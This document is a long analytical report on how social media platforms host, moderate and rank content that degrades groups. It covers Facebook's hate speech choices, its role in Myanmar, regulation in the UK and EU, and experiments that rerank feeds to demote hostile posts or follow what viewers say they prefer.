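In 2019, researchers on a project called "worst of the worst" asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Press Herald reprinted in 2021, five of the ten posts users rated worst were about Black people and two about LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed with these ratings.

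In 2019, 55% of the content that Facebook users reported as most harmful targeted four groups: Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people and Jews. This figure depends on who uses Facebook and who reports posts, so it is not an estimate of how much hate speech each group received.

An internal Facebook document from April 2020 classified about 90% of the hate speech that the company's software removed as contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at white people and men. The software was good at finding common, milder remarks such as "men are pigs", and the rules treated all targets the same. "Contempt" and "inferiority" are close to the definition of humiliation content, so Facebook was measuring such content more directly than most academic studies have. But software that read only text would probably have missed one of the 75 examples, a picture of a chimpanzee with a caption presenting it as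 Michelle Obama.

The researchers proposed that Facebook automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Facebook would still have removed direct threats against anyone. Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021) summarises the reasons given to the Post, which were fears of protecting some vulnerable groups over others and of a backlash from "conservative partners".

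Facebook replied that the full plan would have led to fewer automatic removals, for instance of claims that women are inferior. The objection is fair, because the plan left out women and Mexicans. Facebook's other example, contempt for multiracial people, is puzzling, since they were among the five groups the plan covered.

The executives agreed to stop automatically removing content directed at white people, men and Americans. People familiar with the project told the Post that such half-measures left minorities more likely to encounter racist language, but no published figures show how often users saw hate speech against each group before and after the change. Facebook had told its outside civil rights auditors that it did not record which groups hate speech was directed at. It published an overall rate of hate speech, which it said had fallen to 0.03% of content. Even at that rate, white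 and Black users could see very different amounts of hate speech about their own groups.

These findings show which degrading posts the platform continued to host. Removal also affects ranking indirectly. If filters remove jokes about men more reliably than racist posts, racist posts make up a larger share of the candidate pool, and even a neutral ranker will show relatively more of them.

### Hosting and ranking in Myanmar

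Content that humiliates groups had its gravest consequences in Myanmar, where in 2017 the military killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. For years beforehand, nationalist groups and officials had used dehumanising language about the Rohingya, much of it on Facebook.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in Myanmar, where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, and regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech in the country. In detailed findings quoted by Amnesty International (2022), the mission described the link between hate speech and real-world violence as "more than circumstantial".

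According to press investigations that Amnesty International cites, hundreds of military personnel in Myanmar ran fake accounts and celebrity pages, and in April 2018 Facebook had only five Burmese speakers to moderate content for 18 million users. It had one in mid-2014. All of this could also be true of a platform that showed posts in chronological order. Propaganda can be deadly without a ranking algorithm, too. A study of the Rwandan genocide indicates that killings were 65% to 77% higher in villages that could receive a hateful radio station than in those that could not.

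Amnesty International goes further than the UN mission and argues that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. The most specific evidence comes from a 2020 investigation by Facebook's owner, now called Meta, into a video by U Wirathu, a monk and leading anti-Rohingya figure whom the company had banned in 2018. More than 70% of the video's views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a suggested video after another ends. Amnesty International reports that employees wrote, "we are actively recommending divisive and inciting content".

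This is direct evidence that Facebook recommended the video, but the 70% figure has to be compared with a baseline. The same internal document says chaining accounted for 53% of all time spent on video in Myanmar, and in another passage gives 40%. Views and viewing time are not strictly comparable, but recommendations seem to have brought in a larger share of this video's audience than of a typical video's, though the gap is smaller than the 70% alone suggests. The investigation also took place three years after the atrocities, so it can't show what Facebook was recommending in 2017.

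The earlier evidence about ranking comes mainly from people who tried to resist the hatred. Activists in the Panzagar, or "flower speech", campaign worked with Facebook on stickers that users could post in reply to hateful content. They came to believe Facebook's software counted each sticker as engagement and showed the post to more people. If they were right, objecting to a post helped spread it, as in the worked example. This account rests on the activists' observations, and nobody has published data that would confirm it.

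Amnesty International also cites research by Victoire Rio, who found that the military and nationalist groups asked for likes and shares, wrote clickbait headlines and tagged many accounts. These tactics show that the groups were trying to exploit the ranking, but not how much the ranking helped them.

In response to the Wirathu video, Meta stopped video chaining in Myanmar as an emergency measure. Amnesty International found no sign that Meta had taken a similar step before the 2017 violence. Turning off the feature could have been a useful test, because videos stayed on the platform and only the recommendations changed, but no published figures show whether people then watched fewer videos that degraded the Rohingya.

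Meta declined to answer questions about Amnesty's findings, according to *Amnesty report on Meta finds Facebook algorithm ‘proactively amplified and promoted’ anti-Rohingya* (Ortutay, 2022). Its statement supported holding the military accountable and described its safety work in Myanmar, but did not address the claim about amplification. In 2018 the company had admitted not doing enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence. Both that admission and the remedies that followed concerned moderation. Gizmodo reported that Facebook had taken on 99 native speakers and acted against about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2018. It had found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. Those figures suggest better detection, but they don't include how much hate speech remained or how many people saw it.

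There is therefore strong evidence that Facebook hosted this material and was slow to remove it. It is plausible that its ranking spread the material further before the killings, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and no one has estimated the size of the effect.

### Changing what may be recommended or posted

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules but don't. It left the videos up, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing. In December the company reported that US viewers were spending, on average, 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to.

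YouTube did not publish a list of the videos, so outsiders could not reproduce the figure. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid came closest in 2020, by collecting recommendations from more than a thousand news and information channels over 15 months. They found that recommendations of conspiracy videos fell steeply after YouTube announced the policy, then partly recovered to about 40% below their level at the announcement. The policy therefore probably had a real effect. But some conspiracy videos, such as those claiming that the moon landing was fake, do not target any group, so neither figure shows whether YouTube recommended less contempt for women, Jews or migrants.

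Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. It ended its work with outside fact-checkers in the US, relied more on users to report harmful posts and narrowed its rules on hateful conduct. For example, it began to allow claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. The company argued its moderation had gone "too far" and censored harmless content.

Harrison Dupré reports Meta's statement that hateful conduct violations have remained consistent since 2025. This does not show what the rule change did, because a comparison that begins in 2025 does not cover the period before the new rules, and posts that Meta now permits no longer count as violations. Suppose 10 posts in every 100,000 degraded a group before the change, and all of them broke the rules. If the number doubled to 20 but the new rules permitted half of them, Meta would still report 10 violations.

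Categories whose definitions changed less are more informative. Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.06% to 0.07% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 0.07% to 0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. It attributed the rise to a surge in March. The increase is small, could have causes other than the rule changes, and concerns attacks on individuals rather than groups.

The Nexus Project tested Instagram after the January 2025 change and had no earlier test for comparison, so its results cannot show that the change made feeds more antisemitic. To measure the change's effect, researchers would need to apply the same definition of degrading content to random samples of what people saw before and after it, and no such study appears to exist.

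### Legal duties in the UK and the EU

The children's codes issued by Ofcom, the UK regulator, have been in force since July 2025. Under them, services with a significant risk of harmful content should keep it out of children's recommended feeds or make it much less prominent. Harmful content includes the abuse, hatred and bullying listed in the Online Safety Act. The codes come close to a rule against recommending humiliation content, but they cover only users whom a platform identifies as children and only posts that its software detects as harmful.

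Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what platforms recommended to children in the UK before and after the codes took effect. The test of TikTok by UCL and the University of Kent could serve as a rough baseline. If researchers repeated it with the same types of account and the same definition of misogyny, and found a much smaller rise in misogynistic videos, that would suggest TikTok had changed something relevant, though not necessarily because of the codes.

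The EU's Digital Services Act, which also covers adults, requires platforms to explain how their recommender systems work. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to human dignity and to the right not to suffer discrimination. A post that degrades a group could count as such a risk even if it is legal and everyone who sees it enjoys it. This makes the Act one of the few instruments that directly address harm to the people targeted. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for how much exposure is too much and no method for measuring it.

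The European Commission has begun to use the Act against recommender systems. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the company's switch to a recommender based on its Grok AI model. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the law. The Commission did not measure in either case whether feeds had become less degrading.

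The Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits by independent firms. Unlike researchers' audits, these check compliance rather than what a feed shows. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. They studied the provisions on recommender transparency, minors and advertising, not hostile content. They found that auditors applied the same requirements inconsistently and with little technical depth.

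The audit firms followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed staff and checked that controls existed on the day of the visit. That works for financial records, which stay the same unless someone changes them, but a recommender responds to each user and changes as it learns. A platform's own descriptions can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

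One proposal is for auditors to run test accounts and record what the platform shows them. To study content that humiliates groups, an auditor would need to do this before and after each ranking change and have human coders record which group each post degraded.

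## Trials that demote hostile posts

Brady and colleagues could demote toxic posts on Bluesky by building their own feed. Researchers testing demotion on X, Facebook and Reddit alter the feed on the user's computer after the platform sends it.

### Reordering a feed without the platform's consent

The tool is a browser extension that works "much like an ad blocker", as Beckwith writes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a news release. It works as follows:

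1. The user opens the site in a desktop browser, and the page asks the platform's servers for posts.
2. The extension intercepts the response before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server.
3. A language model or another classifier scores the text of each post against the researchers' criteria.
4. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the page displays them as if the platform had ranked them that way.

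The method requires only the user's consent. It doesn't work in phone apps, where most people read social media, and it can reorder only the posts the platform has sent, unless the researchers add others. Scoring the posts also slows the feed, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount.

### Raising and lowering hostility on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day trial with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

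The researchers used a language model to identify political posts and check each for eight markers of "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". The markers were support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, animosity toward the other party, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of other people, social distance from opponents, and biased judgement of political facts. A post with at least four markers counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

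After three days with normal feeds, the researchers altered the feeds of half the participants for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, and raised exposure by 23%.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
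|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after the trial | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be negligible. The changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the trial, and nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers expected.

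Guess and colleagues had found no such effect from switching users to chronological feeds, a much less specific change. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert attributes the effect on X to one category of hostile political content rather than to algorithms in general.

Adding 11 posts a day changed feelings about as much as demoting an average of 85. One possible reason is that the added posts all agreed with the participant's own politics, while the demoted posts probably included attacks on the participant's party. The audit by Milli and colleagues left open whether people dislike their opponents more after adopting their own side's contempt or after feeling attacked. In the experiment with added posts, contempt from their own side was enough to make participants dislike their opponents more.

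The results on engagement are less clear. Participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Neither difference was significant in the preprint, nor were those in time spent, replies or new posts. The Decoder's report on the published study says that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. A fall of a sixth in the share of posts liked would matter to a platform, but the trial was too small to establish one.

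In an exploratory analysis, hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. This counts against the premise that degrading posts earn more engagement, at least for this kind of hostility. Political posts did get more engagement than non-political ones, so a ranker could still promote hostile posts along with other political posts.

### Five alternative rankers

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They held a competition for new rankers, chose three entries with the help of academic judges and added two of their own. They randomly divided 9,386 US adults among the five rankers and a control group, and compared the groups from September 2024 to February 2025.

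Two of the rankers only reordered posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" raised those that Google's Perspective classifier rated highly for reasoning, personal stories, shared outlook, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" rewarded the same six qualities and subtracted points for nine others, including insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage. It moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a batch of 50.

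Diverse Approval rewarded posts that people value across the political divide. It replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, expected both parties' supporters to find valuable, interesting and engaging. The model gave each post a rating from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and another for an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower rating was its score:

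Bridging score = the lower of the Republican rating and the Democratic rating

An attack on Democrats rated 5 by Republicans and 1 by Democrats would score 1, while a post about hospital funding rated 3 by both would score 3. A ranker that added the ratings would treat the two posts as equal. X uses a similar principle to decide which Community Notes, which are user-written corrections, to show on posts.

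Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political 20% of the feed with posts that contradict expectations about either party, such as posts showing a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Add News inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user had already seen. These articles made up at most 15% of the feed.

### Less polarization, but mixed engagement

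The table shows the effect of each ranker compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day | Positive experiences (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.016 |
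| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | −0.064* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068* |
| Published average | −0.027* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.038* |

The polarization index combines how warmly people feel toward each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it. On the 100-point warmth scale alone, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points. That change is significant only at the 10% level, unlike the change in the full index.

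Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the 2.1 points are a rise in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. About half of the fall in the index came from people cooling toward their own side, so the effect on feelings toward opponents was probably well under half the size of the effect Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

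The ranker that demoted hostile posts had a larger effect than the one that only promoted constructive posts, which suggests that demotion helped. But the team could not reliably distinguish the rankers' effects, according to its summary for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* rates the evidence for promoting civil posts as "Emergent".

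The claim in the summary's title depends largely on the results from X. The ranker that demoted toxic posts increased time spent on X by 16%, but reduced it by 7% on Facebook and 12% on Reddit. The loss on Facebook is similar to the 9% loss that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when they hid toxic posts. The team doesn't know why X was different. People may have spent longer on X because they had to scroll further to find what they wanted, although they also liked, shared and commented more.

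The published average for X also seems to reflect only two of the five rankers. It matches, to three decimal places, the separate estimate for the two rankers that only reordered posts, whereas the five individual effects on X average just 0.13 minutes. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who are equally far into the trial on the same date. The control group's start dates mostly match those of the two reordering rankers, which began in September. The other three began in October, so they contribute almost nothing to the average.

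Diverse Approval, the ranker that most directly rewarded agreement across divides, had the smallest effect on polarization and the worst result on engagement, with its users spending 17% less time on X. The trial therefore supports the claim about engagement for some rankers on some platforms, but not for this one.

People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced or added to what they had chosen to follow. The ranker that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen their experience. None of the five rankers significantly changed support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents or well-being.

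The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker, because it would also apply on phones and give people less reason to write divisive posts. That is plausible, since politicians adapted to Facebook's 2018 change, but a trial that alters individual feeds can't test it.

### Posts that degrade women and minorities

Neither trial measured attitudes toward women, Jews or migrants. Researchers could easily give the same extension a different list of markers, but the existing lists would miss many humiliating posts. Piccardi and colleagues' extension ignored non-political posts, so a joke about women drivers would have stayed in place. A political clip that ridiculed a minister's stammer might have shown only one or two of the eight markers, and a post needed four to be demoted.

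Targets also benefit when fewer people see a mocking post, whether or not viewers' attitudes change. By that measure, the 91% cut in exposure is more encouraging than the two-point change in feelings. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds but have not yet published how much toxic content people saw, so the size of the rankers' effect on exposure is still unknown.

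Agreement across a political divide does little to protect a group that both parties' supporters look down on. If Republicans and Democrats would both rate a joke about disabled people at 4, it passes Diverse Approval's test. With a third rating, for the group the post is about, the joke could fail because of that group's low score. Asking members of the group for that rating would be more reliable than using a language model's estimate, since the team did not systematically validate the model's estimates for the two parties.

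Perspective comes closest to measuring humiliation directly. Its "alienation" score covers text that "portrays someone as inferior", among other things. On test comments, this score had an AUC of 0.93, meaning that a random comment human raters labelled alienating scored higher than a random one they didn't 93% of the time. The stereotyping score had an AUC of 0.88.

Even a classifier with figures this high can flag more harmless posts than degrading ones, because most posts don't degrade anyone. If 20 posts in 1,000 degrade a group, and a classifier of about this quality catches 16 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it would demote 98 harmless posts along with the 16.

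Hostile videos are harder to demote. The Challenge's extension did not move photos and videos that had no caption. For the rest, it relied on the caption and any text description of the image. The compilation of migrants failing a language test could therefore have kept its place or even moved up, because its caption was friendly.

### Contempt without slurs

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested how well AutoMod, the tool that filters live chat on the streaming platform Twitch, finds hate that contains no slurs. They sent it more than 107,000 comments in channels that only the team could see.

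At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments. On two collections of implicit hate, which rarely uses slurs, it flagged only 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, it removed all of those comments. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach people or empower a group.

With error rates like these, a filter can harm the targets of mockery more than the people who mock them. If there were 100 comments that mock migrants without a slur and 20 in which migrants use sensitive words to explain the abuse they face, the filter would catch about 7 of the first kind and up to 18 of the second.

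Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which Hartmann and colleagues found the same two faults in most of the commercial moderation services they tested. These services also blocked reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate. Newer language models may do much better, and Shukla and colleagues say commercial moderation lags behind the best available technology. Piccardi and colleagues' model agreed with trained human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, but it was rating political hostility rather than contempt for minorities.

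### Irony, reclaimed words and testimony

Irony can lead a classifier to mistake mockery for praise, as with "What a triumph for integration" above the clip of migrants, or to mistake a satirist who imitates a racist to ridicule him for a real racist. Challenging Stereotypes instructed its language model to watch for sarcasm and then excluded posts the model rated as highly sarcastic. This is safe when choosing posts to add to a feed, but demoting all sarcasm would also demote the satirist, and exempting it would make it easy for mockery to avoid demotion. Showing the model the whole thread and the author's other posts would help it distinguish satire from mockery, though this would take more time and reduce privacy somewhat.

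A ranker can handle reclaimed words more easily than a moderator can. Stray and colleagues dropped Perspective's profanity score because it flagged too many constructive posts, and they still had separate scores for insults and attacks on identity. A ranker can also treat the same post differently for different viewers. For example, it could leave a joke that uses a reclaimed slur in the feeds of the author's followers, who probably understand it, but not recommend it to strangers.

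The worst mistake would be to demote the targets' own accounts of abuse. The published weights of Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic show how this could happen. A post gains a sixth of its Perspective score for personal story and loses an eighth of its score for each of toxicity, insult and identity attack. It also loses a sixth of its score for stereotyping, but only an eighteenth for each of alienation and moral outrage. The Perspective scores below are invented.

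| Post | Perspective scores | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Mockery of migrants, without a slur | Alienation 0.7, stereotyping 0.5 | −0.12 |
| A migrant's account of abuse, quoting it | Personal story 0.9, moral outrage 0.6, toxicity, insult and identity attack 0.7 each | −0.15 |
| The same account without the quotation | Personal story 0.9, moral outrage 0.6 | +0.12 |

The post in which the migrant quotes the abuse ranks below the post that mocks migrants. Without the quotation, the migrant's post could rank well above the other, though anger about the abuse would still lower its score.

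To demote fewer posts that quote abuse in order to condemn it, the operator could use a language model to judge whether the author endorses the quoted words, and have the ranker ignore words the author condemns. The operator could also ask members of targeted groups to check a random sample of demoted posts. If many turned out to be testimony about abuse, the operator would need to change the ranking weights. Such posts do expose more people to the original abuse, which is a real drawback, but usually one the author has chosen to accept.

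### Who chooses the criteria

Piccardi and colleagues took their eight markers from earlier research that treated them as threats to democracy regardless of party, and they detected no difference in the trial's effect between Democrats and Republicans. Contempt for minorities is not symmetrical in this way. A list of protected groups would reopen the dispute that Facebook's executives had in 2020, while under a rule that treated all groups alike, remarks such as "men are pigs" could make up much of what is demoted.

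Some people will also see demotion as censorship. Chenyan Jia, who helped lead the trial on X, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything", partly because of such concerns. This reply is only partly convincing, because few people will see a post that a platform pushes hundreds of places down. A better reply is that every ranker pushes some posts down, and an engagement score does so using weights that someone at the company chose. The Challenge published its weights, so critics can at least see what it penalises and argue for changes.

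Users could also choose which posts to filter out. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) reports that researchers are studying this option, and some tools already offer it. With *Bouncer* (Philipose, 2026), people type in what they don't want to see on X, even a tone such as "arrogance", and a language model removes matching posts. This avoids imposing the same filter on everyone and lets targets of abuse hide it from their own feeds, but other users can still see those posts.

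## Ranking by what viewers say they want

If engagement is a poor proxy for what people want, a platform could ask them instead. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states, such as their preferences, and not just predict their clicks. Ranking posts by stated preference is the simplest way to do this. It should give viewers a feed they like better, but it may not help the people the posts degrade.

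### Re-ranking twenty tweets

Milli and colleagues tested the idea with the tweets from their audit. They had already asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, and in an exploratory analysis they used the answers to build a new feed:

1. They pooled each user's ten ranked and ten chronological tweets, which gave a little under twenty after removing duplicates.
2. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not.
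3. They kept the ten with the highest scores and broke ties at random.

In a variant, the researchers also subtracted 0.5 points from any tweet that expressed hostility toward a political out-group. A hostile tweet that the user wanted still scored 0.5, more than a harmless one the user was indifferent to, so the penalty only changed the order of tweets that the user wanted equally.

The first four rows of the table compare each feed with the chronological one.

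| Measure | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | +1.11 SD | +1.12 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.11 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Hostility toward the author's political out-group | +0.24 SD | +0.05 SD | −0.25 SD |
| Reader's feeling toward their own out-group | −0.17 SD | −0.10 SD | +0.05 SD |
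| Share of political tweets hostile to the reader's opponents | 34% | 33% | 17% |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility, but almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. In the engagement feed, 46% of political tweets were hostile to one side or the other. Since 34% attacked the reader's opponents, about 12% attacked the reader's own side. Removing all of those would still leave about three quarters of the hostile tweets.

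The tie-break halved hostility toward opponents without making the feed measurably worse for the reader. It could do this because participants wanted most of the tweets they rated. Suppose the feed holds ten tweets and someone wants 14, five of them hostile. Random tie-breaking keeps three or four of the hostile tweets on average, while the variant keeps all nine civil tweets and only one hostile one. If the same person wanted just ten tweets, including the five hostile ones, both methods would keep all five.

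A platform has many more posts to choose from, so it could replace hostile posts with civil ones more easily. But it would predict preferences on a fine scale, where ties are rare, so penalizing hostile posts would sometimes replace one with a post the viewer wants less. The three-point scale may have hidden such losses, because "yes" covers both tweets someone would love and tweets they would mildly like.

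### Satisfied viewers and absent targets

A feed ranked by stated preference reflects only its viewer's wishes. If a Democrat and a Republican both use one, each sees fewer attacks on their own party and about as many on the other.

A small minority gets even less protection. Suppose migrants make up 5% of a platform's users, they all say they don't want posts that mock migrants, and no other user objects to those posts. Ranking by stated preference would remove the posts from only 5% of feeds. As with a personalised engagement score, migrants would see less of the mockery, but its audience would barely shrink.

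Correcting the proxy for the viewer therefore does not correct it for the target, unless viewers themselves object to seeing other people degraded.

### Whether viewers object on reflection

There is some evidence that what viewers say they want differs from what they engage with. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven platforms and collect public evidence on each point. They quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike such content. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which US adults said that platforms amplify hostile content but should not.

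Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. This is weaker support because the team excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences. They also judged quality by the reliability of the source, and a reliable newspaper can still publish a column that demeans migrants.

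Milli and colleagues' data are evidence against the reply, at least for political opponents. If readers objected to seeing their opponents attacked, ranking by stated preference should have reduced the share of such tweets, but it barely changed, from 34% to 33%. This may be partly because the pool of tweets was small and the engagement ranker had chosen about half of it. The tie-break result suggests that readers tolerated hostility more than they sought it, because they were just as satisfied with half as much.

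Which question viewers are asked may matter too. Milli and colleagues asked what people wanted to see when they used Twitter, which invites them to answer as consumers. Facebook has also asked whether a post is "good for the world". According to Cunningham and colleagues, its internal analysis found that posts with very high reach were less likely than average to be rated good for the world and more likely to be rated bad for it. Someone who enjoys a cruel joke might still rate it as bad for the world, though people who despise the group it ridicules may rate it as good.

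### Friends of another race or religion

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found a different effect of stated preferences in a study of race and religion. The researchers audited the Facebook feeds of 662 US users, who shared their screens over Zoom. Interviewers noted the apparent race of the people who wrote the first 60 posts, and users rated each post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In a similar audit of 200 users in India, it ranked posts by people of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, 1.11 places higher.

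For 104 of the US users, the team also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9% of those posts, compared with 50.5% of the first ten in the feed and 44.7% of the ten the user rated highest. The last figure suggests that a stated-preference feed, which the researchers did not build, would have shown about half a post more in every ten by friends of other races than the existing feed did.

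Agan and colleagues attribute the gap to quick, automatic choices. In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers whose names the team had assigned at random. When rushed, they were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own race and gender, compared with 1.4 points when they had plenty of time. In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant preference in either condition, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

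On Twitter, by contrast, the stated-preference feed contained the largest share of posts from the reader's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party partly by deliberate choice. This is plausible, since many people would openly defend disliking a party but would be ashamed to dislike a race. Shame could also have affected what participants in Agan and colleagues' study told an interviewer, although none of the 50 people the team asked about the study's purpose mentioned race.

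Agan and colleagues recorded who had written a post, while Milli and colleagues recorded its politics and whom it attacked. A white user may want to see a Black friend's wedding photos and still enjoy a white friend's joke about migrants. The Facebook result therefore doesn't show that ranking by stated preferences would reduce contempt for ethnic or religious minorities.

In the transcription experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the racist post drew more clicks but less enjoyment. If most viewers react this way, ranking by stated preference would demote open racial hatred. It might demote amusing mockery much less, since viewers can enjoy that without thinking of themselves as hateful.

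### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Instead of rating posts one at a time, users could say which principles their feed should reflect. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system with Schwartz's 19 values, the same set that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X. GPT-4o scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1:

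Score = sum of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post) over all 19 values

In one experiment, 141 people compared X's ranking of their own feed with one based on a value they held strongly. They identified the value-based feed 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the result 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved more.

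The new order's average rank correlation with X's was only 0.06, which means that the two feeds agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. The team concludes that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But randomly shuffling the feed would also produce a correlation near zero, and the experiments tested whether people could recognise their feeds, not whether they preferred them.

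Among the people who could move all 19 sliders, the values that gained most included caring, tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare. This somewhat supports the idea that viewers care about others when asked to reflect.

Ranking by the values viewers choose may not protect the groups that posts humiliate, because a post scores 0 for tolerance whether it contradicts tolerance or has nothing to do with it. A user who turns tolerance up will see more posts that praise it, but a post mocking migrants gets the same tolerance score as a photo of a cat. If the mocking post also presents migrants as a danger, it might score 3 for the security of society. When the user gives that value a weight of 0.5, the post gains 1.5 points and ranks above the cat photo, even though the user asked for more tolerance. Allowing negative scores for posts that contradict a value would fix this particular fault.

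Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest limiting how far users can move a value from its usual level in the population, so that nobody can completely remove competing values from their feed. Such a limit could stop a user from removing all tolerance from a feed but would not cap the amount of contempt.

### What surveys add to working rankers

No platform can ask viewers about every post, so platforms that use surveys ask about a small random sample and train a model to predict the answers for the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already doing this.

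Predictions of how viewers will answer are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still improve a feed when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

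Facebook also trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. People gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, yet using the model in ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. This is the most relevant of these results for content that humiliates groups, though inflammatory posts don't necessarily degrade anyone.

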